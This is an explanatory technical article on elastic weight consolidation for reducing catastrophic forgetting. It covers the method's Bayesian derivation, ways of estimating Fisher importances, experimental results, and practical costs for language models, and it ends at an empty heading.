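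The example depends on B having many solutions, one of which lies in a direction that raises A's loss only slightly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect the same of large networks because they have more parameters than a task needs, so there is probably a solution for B close to the old solution for A. If B had required θ₁ itself to reach 1, with L_B = ½(θ₁ − 1)², EWC at λ = 1 would have stopped at 0.09 and learned very little of B. When two objectives compete for the same parameter, EWC finds a compromise but can't remove the conflict.

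EWC also works better in this example than it would in a real network, because L_A is an exact quadratic, training on A ended exactly at the minimum of L_A, the importances are the true curvatures, and neither parameter changes the effect of the other.

### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the penalty by treating training as a search for the most probable parameters given the data. Before seeing any data, one has a prior distribution p(θ) over possible parameter values. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to values that explain the data well. For two datasets D_A and D_B, the logarithm of the posterior is

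log p(θ|D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B|θ) + log p(θ|D_A) − log p(D_B|D_A)

The last term does not contain θ, so it does not affect which θ is best. (The original paper has p(D_B) there, a harmless slip that *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) corrects.) The first term concerns only B. D_A affects the best θ only through the middle term, the posterior after A, which therefore serves as the prior for B. The remaining step is to replace that posterior with something a computer can store.

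The derivation relies on six assumptions. Language models satisfy the assumption about the form of the loss fairly well. The assumptions that fit them least well are that training on task A ended at a minimum and that the posterior there is Gaussian.

Replacing log p(D_B|θ) with −L_B requires the loss to be a negative log-likelihood, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Pretraining and instruction training meet this condition because their loss is minus the log-probability of the next token. DPO also meets it, because its loss is minus the log-probability of the preferences people expressed. Preference training with PPO does not, because it maximises a reward on responses that the model generates and has no fixed dataset whose probability it raises. Adding the EWC penalty to PPO still makes sense as a way to protect A, but the sum no longer corresponds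 to a posterior.

**The datasets are independent given θ.** Once θ is known, D_A must provide no further information about D_B. Otherwise the first term would be log p(D_B|θ, D_A), and computing it would still require the old data. Language-model training violates this assumption in small ways. An instruction set may repeat pages from the pretraining corpus, which then count twice, and the responses people rank in preference training often come from the model trained on D_A. The second violation matters less than it seems to, because the loss models only which response people chose, not how the responses were generated.

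A larger difficulty is that the formula favors a single θ that explains both datasets, while developers often want B to override part of A. For example, a web corpus contains insults, and preference training is meant to stop the model from writing them. A faithful Bayesian update would still count the insults as evidence about how text continues, and EWC likewise protects what the model learned from A, whether or not developers want to keep it.

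### Whether training on A ended at a minimum

The posterior after A is a function of billions of variables, and no one can write it down or store it. EWC approximates its logarithm near θ*. For a small change δ = θ − θ*,

−log p(θ|D_A) ≈ constant + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient at θ* and H the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum g is zero and no direction has negative curvature, so only a bowl-shaped quadratic remains. This is the Laplace approximation, which the physicist David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992.

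If training stopped short of a minimum, the penalty leaves out the slope term g·δ, which can be larger than the curvature term for small moves. For a parameter with a slope of 0.5 and an importance of 10, a move of 0.01 uphill adds 0.005 to the loss on A through the slope, which EWC ignores, and only 0.0005 through the curvature.

Developers usually stop pretraining when the planned compute runs out, not when the loss stops falling. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the second derivatives of the loss for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a sample of Wikipedia text. It finds very large negative values, which means the model is not at a minimum on that text. The same may not be true on the model's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

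In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own models, with up to 787 million parameters. They found some negative curvature throughout, though it was generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature. A quadratic with any negative curvature has no lowest point, so training on it diverges at every learning rate, but the real training runs remained stable.

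Negative curvature is a less serious fault for EWC than a missing slope, which causes forgetting. The importances are averages of squares and can't be negative, so in a direction of negative curvature the penalty discourages a move that would have lowered the loss on A. This reduces plasticity somewhat but does not cause forgetting.

Some evidence also supports the quadratic approximation. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, pretrained a model of 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and saved a copy after every tenth of the run. They continued training each copy on a quadratic approximation of the loss, then measured the true loss of the result. For the copy saved nine-tenths of the way through, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for the next 8 to 10% of the token budget, depending on the batch size. For the copy saved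 halfway through, it stayed that accurate for at most 2% of the budget, and for two of the three batch sizes it failed almost at once.

Their curvature matrix is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for next-token prediction equals the Fisher information, so the result supports EWC's choice. But they used the full matrix, while EWC uses only the diagonal, and they kept the slope, which EWC drops. They also continued training on the same kind of text. Fine-tuning on a new objective can push the parameters in directions the old training never took, and the approximation may fail sooner there.

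The premise also depends on how task A is defined. Even when the average pretraining loss is at a minimum, the loss on French text alone can have a nonzero gradient. A developer who estimates importance from French text to protect the model's French would then be using a formula that wrongly assumes this gradient is zero.

### The Gaussian and its precision

If −log p(θ|D_A) is quadratic with its minimum at θ*, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on θ* with precision (inverse variance) H. The higher a parameter's precision, the narrower the range of values that fit the data about equally well.

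The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as Gaussian around θ*. The tutorial *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (2021) states that this requires the posterior to be smooth and concentrated around its highest point. Neural networks don't meet this condition. According to *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), the posterior of a modern network has many separate peaks, and the Laplace approximation captures only the one where training stopped. Some of the extra peaks exist because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives a distant θ without changing the network's behaviour.

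EWC loses little by ignoring distant peaks, because it starts from θ* and needs only a good solution nearby. The shape of the nearby peak matters more. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) lists severe underfitting as a known fault of the Laplace approximation, meaning that networks with parameters drawn from the Gaussian fit the training data badly. The Gaussian must therefore treat some harmful parameter changes as harmless, and EWC would allow the same changes. The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) addresses a related problem, that stochastic or unfinished training ends away from a minimum, by deriving a different centre for the approximation.

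**The precision is the Fisher information.** EWC does not compute H. It substitutes the Fisher information, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues choose for three properties: near a minimum it equals the second derivative of the loss, it needs only first derivatives, and it is never negative. With N_A examples in the old dataset, Huszár writes the substitution as

H ≈ N_A F + H_prior

and gives as its condition that the model predicts A almost perfectly. A language model never does, because the next word is often open. A weaker condition is enough if F uses outputs drawn from the model. The two sides then agree as long as the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so that words to which it gives a 30% chance turn up 30% of the time.

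A near-perfect fit makes the Fisher information a good approximation of the curvature, but also makes it small. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that the importance shrinks towards zero as a model becomes confident and correct. Many implementations compute F from the labels in the data, so the squared gradient at the correct answer's output is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of that answer. An answer with p = 0.6 contributes 0.16, while one with p = 0.99 contributes 0.0001. A fact that a language model completes with near certainty would therefore receive almost no protection.

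EWC drops H_prior, but Huszár keeps it, using the prior that corresponds to weight decay. Every parameter then has at least a small importance, even where F_i is zero.

The factor N_A disappears as well, and λ takes its place. If L_B is an average per token, Bayes' rule, taken literally, gives λ = N_A/N_B, the ratio of the sizes of the two datasets. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 15 million, λ would be a million, and the new data could hardly move any parameter that the old data had constrained even weakly. In practice, developers search for a λ that gives an acceptable balance between A and B. λ then reflects how much they care about A, and EWC approximates the posterior only in the relative sizes of the importances.

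H has an entry for every pair of parameters, which would be 64 billion billion numbers for a model with 8 billion parameters. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal entries. This assumes that the effect of changing one parameter never depends on another, which is not true of neural networks in general.

Under these premises, the log-posterior after A becomes −½ N_A Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)² plus a constant. Negating this, adding L_B and writing λ for N_A gives the EWC loss.

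### The penalty without Bayes' rule

Two other routes lead to nearly the same penalty from weaker premises. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, begins with a demand: the loss on each old example should stay where it was. One can enforce this softly by penalising the squared change in each example's loss. For a small δ, the loss on example n changes by about g_n·δ, where g_n is its gradient at θ*. The average squared change over N examples is then

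(1/N) Σ (g_n·δ)² = δᵀ [ (1/N) Σ g_n g_nᵀ ] δ

The diagonal of the matrix in square brackets holds the average squared gradient for each parameter. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, this is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, the version of the Fisher information that uses the labels in the data. The derivation does not assume a posterior or that training reached a minimum. It works for any loss with a gradient, including earlier training objectives that were not likelihoods.

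One drawback of the changed premise is that the penalty also resists improvements on old examples, because a squared change in the loss is the same whether the loss rises or falls by a given amount. The new premise also explains why the penalty only weakly protects well-learned examples. Small parameter changes barely affect their loss, so to first order there is nothing to preserve. As Wiest observes, later training can still ruin them.

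The penalty can also be derived from the KL divergence. When F uses outputs drawn from the model, the divergence between the old model's predictions and the new model's, averaged over inputs from A, is approximately ½ δᵀFδ for small δ. The EWC penalty is a diagonal approximation to λ times that divergence. Preference training already has a KL term, but developers compute it exactly, on the new prompts. EWC approximates the divergence on the old inputs, using stored numbers instead of the inputs themselves. The divergence is always at its minimum when the model hasn't changed, whether or not training on A had finished, so the missing slope term is not a problem if the aim is to preserve the model's behaviour.

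All these derivations require δ to be small, and Su and Zhang's failed predictions suggest that real forgetting can lie well outside the range where a local approximation holds. A developer cannot determine from any of the derivations' premises how far to trust the quadratic in a given fine-tuning run.

### More than two objectives

Language models usually go through several stages after pretraining, and the original paper is less clear about this case. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest training on a third objective, C, with one penalty around the parameters saved after A and another around those saved after B. Huszár shows that this counts A twice. The parameters saved after B already reflect A, because the penalty for A was active while the model learned B.

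The error appears even with a single parameter. Let L_A = ½θ² and L_B = ½(θ − 2)². EWC with λ = 1 ends training on B at θ = 1, which is halfway between the two minima and minimises the sum of the losses. The sum of two penalties of importance 1, centred on θ = 0 and θ = 1, is lowest at θ = 0.5, so the model would drift back towards A during training on C. Huszár's correction uses one penalty, centred on the latest parameters, with the importances added together. In this example, the penalty has centre 1 and importance 2, and it equals L_A + L_B up to a constant.

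Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) answered in *Reply to Huszár* that their penalty is empirically valid. This is compatible with Huszár's criticism, because he had noted that a separate λ for each objective can offset the bias towards earlier objectives, so experiments that tune λ might never reveal it. Van de Ven's comparisons use the single-penalty version.

Both versions add importances together, so the penalty for changing a weight can only grow. Kirkpatrick and colleagues analyzed the effect in a linear network with 1,000 weights that learns random patterns one after another. With plain gradient descent, the trace of the first pattern faded slowly until the network had seen about as many patterns as it had weights, then exponentially. With EWC, the trace kept fading slowly, and around that point the network retained more patterns than with plain gradient descent. After more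 patterns, EWC did worse because the weights had become too constrained to store anything new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this decline in their larger experiments, probably because those networks were well below capacity.

### Shuffled digits and Atari games

The first of those experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied one random shuffling of the pixels to every image. The tasks are therefore equally hard but need different solutions. The researchers trained a small fully connected network on three such tasks in turn, without returning to earlier data.

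With plain training, the network started forgetting the first task as soon as the second began, and forgot more as training went on. A uniform penalty slowed this forgetting considerably but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned each new task without forgetting the old ones, as in the two-parameter example.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues then compared EWC with dropout on a longer sequence of tasks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the best earlier remedy for forgetting. They tried 50 combinations of settings for it and, when performance across all tasks so far began to slip, restored the weights that had done best on the previous tasks. Dropout still failed as tasks accumulated, while errors under EWC grew only modestly.

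Shuffled digits are a favourable test, however, because the tasks never contradict each other and the network has room for all of them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the weight importances for pairs of tasks and found little overlap in the early layers when the shuffling covered most of the image. The network largely used different weights to process each kind of input and shared the later layers that classify the digit. A language model being fine-tuned on Python, by contrast, processes it with many of the same weights that it uses for French.

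In the second, harder experiment, an agent learned ten Atari games in sequence with a deep Q-network, which estimates the future score from each possible action. The games came in random order, and the agent returned to them several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scaled each game's score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level, capped it at 1, and added up the ten results. They repeated this with ten different sets of games and four random seeds for each.

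Agents with plain training never learned to play more than one game at a time, and their total score stayed below 1 out of 10. Agents with EWC learned several games and could still play them later, but their total score was lower than that of ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

Besides EWC, those agents had a module that recognised which game they were playing, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a few parameters in every layer reserved for each game. Their network had about four times as many parameters as the standard one. The penalty, with λ at 400, applied to a game only after 20 million frames of play. The scores with and without EWC began to differ when the agents returned to protected games, so the result reflects both remembering a game and resuming its training. It shows that the penalty can work outside image classification, but not how much EWC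 would achieve alone.

### Noise in the parameters rated unimportant

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the importance values caused the shortfall on Atari, so they tested those values directly. They trained an agent on a single game, added random noise to its weights, and recorded how the score fell as the noise grew. In one version, they added the same amount of noise to every parameter. In another, they added more noise to parameters with lower importance, which imitates the changes EWC permits. In the last, they added noise only to parameters with no importance, which should have had no effect.

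The agent tolerated noise shaped by the importances better than noise applied equally to all parameters, so the Fisher diagonal carries information about which parameters matter. But noise confined to the "unimportant" parameters did as much harm as noise shaped by the importances. Both results held whichever game the agent had learned.

They concluded that the method was overconfident about some parameters being unimportant, and that its chief limitation was probably that it "under-estimates parameter uncertainty". The phrase is confusing because the derivation implies the opposite. The Gaussian leaves a parameter with zero importance completely free, so when EWC underestimates a parameter's importance, the Gaussian is too wide and the uncertainty about the parameter's value is too high. The phrase fits better if it refers to uncertainty about the importances themselves. EWC computes them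 at a single setting of the parameters, which the paper calls a significant weakness, and the paper describes its Laplace approximation as "crude".

If the importances were exactly zero, dropping the off-diagonal terms can't explain the result. An average of squared gradients is zero only if the gradient was zero on every example, which makes the off-diagonal entries for that parameter zero too. More likely causes are the size of the noise and the limited sample, which was 100 small batches of play for the ten-game agents. If a hidden unit is switched off in every sampled frame, all the weights leading into it have zero gradient and so get an importance of zero. A new situation in the game, or a large enough change to those weights, can switch the unit on.

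## Estimating which parameters matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that EWC's importance estimates give some information about which parameters matter but miss some important ones. The quality of the estimates depends partly on how developers compute them.

### The exact definition

Written out in full, the Fisher information of parameter i is an average inside another average:

F_i = E_x [ E_y [ ( ∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i )² ] ] at θ = θ*

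E stands for expectation, an average weighted by probability. The outer one averages over inputs x from A, and the inner one averages over every output y that the trained model could give, so the calculation doesn't use the dataset's labels. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.99. Suppose also that a certain parameter shifts the right answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) one for one. The derivative of log p is then 0.01 for the right answer and −0.99 for the wrong one, so

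F = 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

Nearly all of this comes from an answer the model almost never gives. Leaving that answer out gives 0.0001, about a hundredth of the correct value.

### Five estimates

Van de Ven describes five published ways of computing F_i. In the table, p_y is the model's probability for output y, and g_y is the derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to the parameter.

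| Estimate | Formula | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Average over all x of Σ p_y g_y² | Very slow, because every possible y needs its own gradient |
| Exact on a subset | The same, over n random inputs | Misses whatever the n inputs don't exercise |
| Sampled labels | Average over all x of g_y², with one y drawn from the model | Right on average, but noisy |
| Empirical | Average over all x of g_y², with y taken from the data | Too small where the model fits its labels too well, too large where labels are wrong |
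| Batched | Average over batches of (mean g_y in the batch)², with y taken from the data | Gradients of opposite sign cancel before squaring |

In the two-answer example, a sampled label gives 0.0001 with 99% probability and 0.98 with 1% probability. The average over many samples is correct, but a small sample may contain none of the rare large values. The empirical estimate gives 0.0001 for every example labelled with the right answer. Its average matches the exact value only if the other answer appears in 1% of the data, which is the probability the model assigns to it.

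The batched estimate fails even then. Take 100 examples, of which 99 have a gradient of 0.01 and one has −0.99. The average of the squares is 0.0099, as it should be, but the gradients add up to zero, so squaring their mean gives zero. In general, if the gradients average m and their squares average F, the expected square of the mean of b independent gradients is

m² + (F − m²)/b

At a minimum of the loss on A, m is zero and the result is F/b. A batch size of 128 therefore makes every importance estimate 128 times too small, which a larger λ can correct. Away from a minimum, the m² term does not shrink as the batch grows, so with large batches the estimate mostly reflects the slope of the average loss. Changing λ cannot fix this.

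Developers use the batched version because it is convenient. PyTorch, the usual software for training networks, returns one combined gradient per batch, while the other estimates need a separate gradient for each example. Van de Ven found the batched version in two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and thinks it is probably the most common version in the field.

### How much the choice matters

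Van de Ven compared the five estimates on Split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided into five tasks of two classes each. The network had a separate output layer for each task. The table gives the average accuracy on all five tasks over 30 runs, with the best λ for each estimate.

| Estimate | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact on 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
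| Sampled labels | 83.8 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.3 | 817 |
| Batched, 128 examples each | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 | 627 |

The crudest estimate scored about 14 points higher than training without the penalty, and the best scored less than two points higher than the crudest. The standard error is about 0.7 points for each of the five estimates and 1.3 points for training without the penalty. Van de Ven calls the advantage of the exact versions substantial, but it is 1.6 points, only about one and a half times its standard error if the runs were independent. The comparison between sampled and empirical labels is inconclusive.

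The best penalty strength varied much more. On Split MNIST, an easier digit test, all five estimates reached about 99%, but the batched one needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. The factor of b probably accounts for much of that gap. A researcher who copies λ from another paper but uses a different estimate may end up with almost no penalty, or with one so strong that it blocks learning. Van de Ven therefore advises against copying λ, and recommends exact computation on fewer examples when time is short.

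That advice is hard to follow for a language model because the exact estimate needs a gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each would require 25 billion gradients.

The empirical estimate needs only one gradient per position, but that is still 500,000 gradients, and the software normally returns just one per document. Squaring the document's gradient gives a batched estimate, even with a batch size of one, because each document is a batch of tokens.

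Sampling labels from the model avoids this problem. A developer can keep the real text as the context, draw one token from the model at each position, and square the whole document's gradient computed with those tokens as labels. The gradients of tokens drawn this way average zero, so the unwanted products between positions cancel on average. In *Fishers for Free*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) make the same point about batches in general, that combining gradients before squaring introduces bias if the labels come from the data but not if they come from the model. The method requires 500 gradients for the 500 documents, though the estimate is noisy for tokens that the model predicts with near certainty.

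Wiest used sampled tokens in one of the few controlled comparisons on a language model. He trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence, in every possible order, with two random seeds per order. He chose λ on validation data and estimated importance only for the LoRA corrections, using 64 examples per task. The final average score was 57.6% with sampled tokens, 57.0% with the empirical Fisher and 57.0% with no penalty. Training on all three tasks together gave 63.9%. Runs with the same method typically differed by about four points. EWC barely helped in this test with either estimate, so a better estimate of the same quantity may not be enough.

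### Confident answers and wrong labels

The empirical Fisher gives the least protection to examples that the model has learned best. To fix this, Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of every logit while computing the importances. The right answer then has a low probability, so its gradient is large.

They tested the change on a model that learned four image-and-text tasks one after another. The second task was to judge whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, where guessing is right about 50% of the time. By the end of training, accuracy on this task had fallen from 72.9% to 52.1% with ordinary EWC, but only from 72.8% to 66.5% with reversed logits.

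Their separate image-classification tests used PyCIL, whose version of EWC uses the batched estimate, so the ordinary EWC baseline in those tests is probably weaker than it could have been. When Wiest tried logit reversal on Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 59.7%, the same as ordinary EWC, even though he had tuned both methods on the scores he reported.

Wiest's own correction divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the model's output, so a confident answer counts about as much as an uncertain one. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renderings of objects, the correction raised accuracy by 2.0 points over EWC in a test with held-out data. It made no difference in the language-model test above.

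The same correction limits the influence of wrong labels, which produce large gradients because the model assigns them low probability. Wiest trained a small two-class network on data with 5% of the labels flipped. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% after the correction. Web text contains typing errors and garbled passages, to which a language model also assigns low probability. Computing the empirical Fisher on such text may therefore direct much of the protection to parameters that affect how the model handles errors.

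### What the diagonal leaves out

Even exact values of F_i can mislead, because EWC discards every entry of the Fisher matrix that links two parameters. Take

L_A = 5(θ₁ − θ₂)²
L_B = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)²

and suppose that training on A ended at (0, 0). L_A depends only on the difference between the parameters, so moving both to (1, 1) costs A nothing and solves B perfectly. But the curvature of L_A is 10 in each parameter taken alone, so the diagonal penalty at λ = 1 is 5θ₁² + 5θ₂². Both parameters then settle where

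10θ = 2 − 2θ

which gives (1/6, 1/6) and leaves L_B at about 1.39. EWC blocks most of the learning to prevent damage that would not have happened.

The diagonal approximation can also make the penalty too small. A move to (1, −1) raises L_A by 20, but the penalty for it is only 10. The true curvature is zero when the parameters move together and 20 when they move in opposite directions. The diagonal approximation gives a curvature of 10 in every direction, so EWC is no better than a uniform penalty in this example.

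Language models contain many pairs of weights whose changes can cancel out. In an attention layer, the model multiplies vectors called queries by vectors called keys, so in the standard design, doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the output the same. Both changes still increase a diagonal penalty.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured how much of the Fisher matrix the diagonal approximation leaves out. They trained an image-generating network small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in memory. The approximation's error was nearly as large as the matrix itself, so almost all of the matrix's total size lay in the discarded entries. This error overstates the practical harm, because the discarded entries vastly outnumber the diagonal ones and can dominate the total even if each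 is small.

In that network, the gradients of different examples mostly lay along the same line. If u is a vector along that line, a single penalty on (u·δ)² captures most of the matrix and needs no more storage than the diagonal. It would also solve the two-parameter example exactly, because L_A there changes only along (1, −1). When Wang and colleagues combined this penalty with replay of generated images, forgetting on ImageNet-1k fell by more than half compared with replay alone or replay with diagonal EWC. Their explanation for the shared direction depends on how diffusion models remove noise from images, so there is little reason to expect a language model's gradients to line up this way.

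A more general answer is to replace the diagonal approximation with a Kronecker-factored one, as in a version of EWC by Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber that Van de Ven points to. If a layer's input is a and the gradient at its output is s, the gradient for the weight in row j and column k is s_j a_k. Each entry of the layer's Fisher matrix is therefore the average of a product of two entries of s and two entries of a. The approximation averages the s products and the a products separately, then multiplies the two averages.

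For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the full matrix has 281 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million, roughly twice the number of weights. The factors preserve links between weights in the same layer, but the usual version omits links between separate weight matrices, such as those for queries and keys.

### Importance without the Fisher information

Synaptic intelligence, which Friedemann Zenke and colleagues proposed in 2017, measures importance during training on A. At each step, it multiplies the negative of a parameter's gradient by the parameter's change, which gives that parameter's approximate share of the fall in the loss. It adds up these shares over the whole run and divides by the squared distance the parameter has travelled, plus a small constant ξ to avoid division by zero:

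importance = Σ (−gradient × change) / (total change² + ξ)

If a single parameter moves a distance d to the minimum of a loss with curvature h, the loss falls by ½hd². Dividing by d² gives an importance of h/2, so in this simple case the method recovers the curvature up to a constant factor.

Noise inflates importance estimates accumulated during training. Under plain gradient descent, a step changes the parameter by −η times its gradient, so each step adds η times the squared gradient to the estimate, even if the gradient is pure noise. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, describes the same weakness and finds that noise also dominates the empirical Fisher when the sample is small. Someone who downloads a finished model also can't compute the accumulated estimate for its original training, because they can't record that training after the fact.

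Memory aware synapses, which Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids that limitation and does not need labels. It measures how much a small change in each parameter affects the size of the model's output vector. Liu and Chang show that this can protect the wrong parameters. A very negative logit adds as much to the vector's size as a very positive one, even though the answer it represents already has almost no chance. At any point in a text, the great majority of a language model's tokens have very negative logits, which could account for most of the measured importance.

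Memory aware synapses did better than EWC in one test and worse in another. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, whose classes the network learned in five equal groups, Liu and Chang report a final accuracy of 45.3% for memory aware synapses, 20.8% for EWC and 17.8% for synaptic intelligence. On ImageNet-R, Wiest found 46.0% for memory aware synapses and 64.2% for EWC. The two tests used different networks and different versions of EWC, so neither ranking is a safe guide to language models.

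Li and colleagues save the cost of a separate calculation by reusing a record that the Adam optimiser already keeps. For each parameter, Adam maintains a running average of the squared batch gradient:

v_new = β₂ v_old + (1 − β₂)(mean gradient of the batch)²

This is close to the batched estimate, except that it averages over recent training steps, when the parameters had slightly different values. At the usual setting of β₂ = 0.999, roughly the last thousand steps account for most of the average.

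On Split CIFAR-100, EWC scored 75.3% with Adam's record and 76.0% with the empirical Fisher. On shuffled digits, the scores were 94.5% and 94.6%. Computing the Fisher took about 20 minutes, while loading the record took less than a second. However, λ had to be retuned for Adam's record. With the value tuned for the Fisher, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell to 61.5%.

Li and colleagues note that developers do not usually release the optimiser's record with a model. The record also describes only the most recent training, so after preference training it contains almost nothing about pretraining. A developer would need to save a copy at the end of each stage worth protecting. Some later versions of EWC instead estimate each parameter's importance from how far it moved, which requires only saved weights.

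### Importances that accumulate

A model that goes through several stages has several sets of importances. Huszár's correction for double-counting uses one penalty, anchored at the latest parameters:

½ Σ (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i + …)(θ_i − θ*_i)²

This form also saves storage, because a developer can add each new set of importances to a running total and keep only two numbers per parameter, however many stages there are. After five stages, a model with 8 billion parameters would need 16 billion stored numbers, compared with 80 billion if each stage had a separate penalty.

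Separate penalties can still be useful if a developer plans to repeat a stage, since its old penalty must first come out of the sum. Huszár shows how to place them without double-counting. Take again the losses L_A = ½θ² and L_B = ½(θ − 2)², for which EWC ends training on B at θ = 1. The centre of B's penalty should be

(2 × 1 − 1 × 0) / 1 = 2

Here 2 is the total importance, 1 is the latest parameter value, and the subtracted term is A's importance times A's centre. The result is the minimum of L_B, which training never reached.

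Huszár calls EWC "remarkably effective" in the published version of his objection, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018), and questions only its extension beyond two tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues defended that extension on empirical grounds.

Huszár's single penalty still grows with every stage. *NORACL* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear network of fixed size, this growth makes the share of new information that the weights can store fall as a power of the number of tasks. In the one-parameter case, if every stage has the same importance and λ is 1, the eleventh stage moves the parameter only one-eleventh of the way to its new best value.

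Online EWC slows this growth by discounting older importances. The update in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) is

F_total = F_new + γ F_previous total

with γ between 0 and 1. (Van de Ven also uses the name for Huszár's version, which has no discount.) At γ = 0.9, with equal importances at every stage, the total never exceeds ten times that of a single stage, so a new objective can always move the parameter about a tenth of the way. In return, the model gradually loses its protection for the oldest stages. For a language model, the oldest stage is pretraining, usually the one that developers most want to preserve. After five later stages, its importances would count for 59% of their original value.

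### When the model must work out which task it faces

Van de Ven told the network which task each image came from, a setup called task-incremental learning. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all the classes it has seen without being told the task. Li and colleagues tested only task-incremental learning, because earlier work had found that EWC does poorly at class-incremental learning.

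In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) tested EWC on datasets of digits, bird species and everyday sounds. They trained networks on half of the classes in a dataset, then added the rest one at a time. Their score divides a network's accuracy on all classes so far by the accuracy of a network trained on everything at once. EWC averaged 0.087, compared with 0.085 for an unprotected network. The best method scored 0.818, but it stored all the old training data and replayed it.

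EWC did much better when the network learned only two very different tasks, classifying birds and sounds. It scored 0.913, against 0.600 without protection. Several other methods did well when the tasks came in one order, but only EWC retained the first task and learned the second in both orders. Kemker and colleagues suggest that EWC works best when tasks rely on different features and so compete less for the same weights.

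Liu and Chang's results suggest almost complete forgetting with EWC in the class-incremental setting. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, EWC's final accuracy was 20.8% with 5 equal groups of classes, 10.6% with 10 and 5.3% with 20. These scores are close to the 20%, 10% and 5% that a network would get by recognising the latest group perfectly and nothing else.

Suppose a network trained with EWC learns cats and dogs, then cars and ships. During the second stage, every correct answer is a vehicle, so training lowers the loss by making "cat" and "dog" less likely for any image. EWC's parameter importances come from the first stage, when the network never had to tell a cat from a car. They can therefore protect the distinction between cats and dogs, but they contain no information about the boundary between animals and vehicles.

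A language model uses the same output vocabulary for every task, and usually only the prompt indicates the task. An instruction such as "Translate this into French" names the task, which resembles task-incremental learning. With other prompts the model must infer the task, as in the experiment with invented biographies, where EWC preserved almost none of the old performance. A developer who tests EWC only with prompts that name the task will probably overestimate how much it has preserved.

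## Applying elastic weight consolidation to language models

Most tests of importance estimates use small image classifiers, and the researchers still have all the old training data. Large language models are harder to protect from forgetting. The anchor and the importances take up a lot of memory, and the old task is all of pretraining. Usually only the model's developer has the pretraining data.

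### Memory for two extra copies of the model

EWC stores the anchor and the importances, which are each as large as the model. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, so EWC needs another 28 GB. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this extra memory as a reason why EWC is difficult to apply to large pretrained models.

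How much the 28 GB matters depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter: two each for the weight and its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for Adam's two running averages. That comes to 112 GB, which EWC raises by a quarter. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 14 GB and the trainable correction very little. The frozen weights can also serve as the anchor, so only the importances are extra, but they still double the memory needed for weights. (Both sums leave out the activations, which depend on the batch size and the length of the text.)

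Estimating the importances takes little computing time because a sample of the old data is enough. Searching for a good λ takes much more, since every candidate value needs its own training run.

### Text that stands in for pretraining

A developer without the pretraining data has to estimate each parameter's importance from other text, and the choice of text determines what the penalty protects. The importance is an average over the chosen examples. If these are all exam questions in English, a parameter that matters only for writing French gets an importance near zero, and later training can change it almost freely.

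The sample used to estimate each weight's importance can be small. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, used between 0.1% and 10% of an old dataset and saw no significant change in performance. However, they sampled data from the old task itself. When other text stands in for that data, its variety probably matters more than its amount.

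The usual argument for EWC is that the old data is no longer available to replay. That argument is weaker when a developer has a good substitute for the data, because the substitute could be replayed during the later training. EWC still uses the substitute only once, to estimate each parameter's importance beforehand, so the later training has no extra examples to process. Versions of EWC that judge importance by how far each parameter moved need no substitute.

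### Fact-checking models

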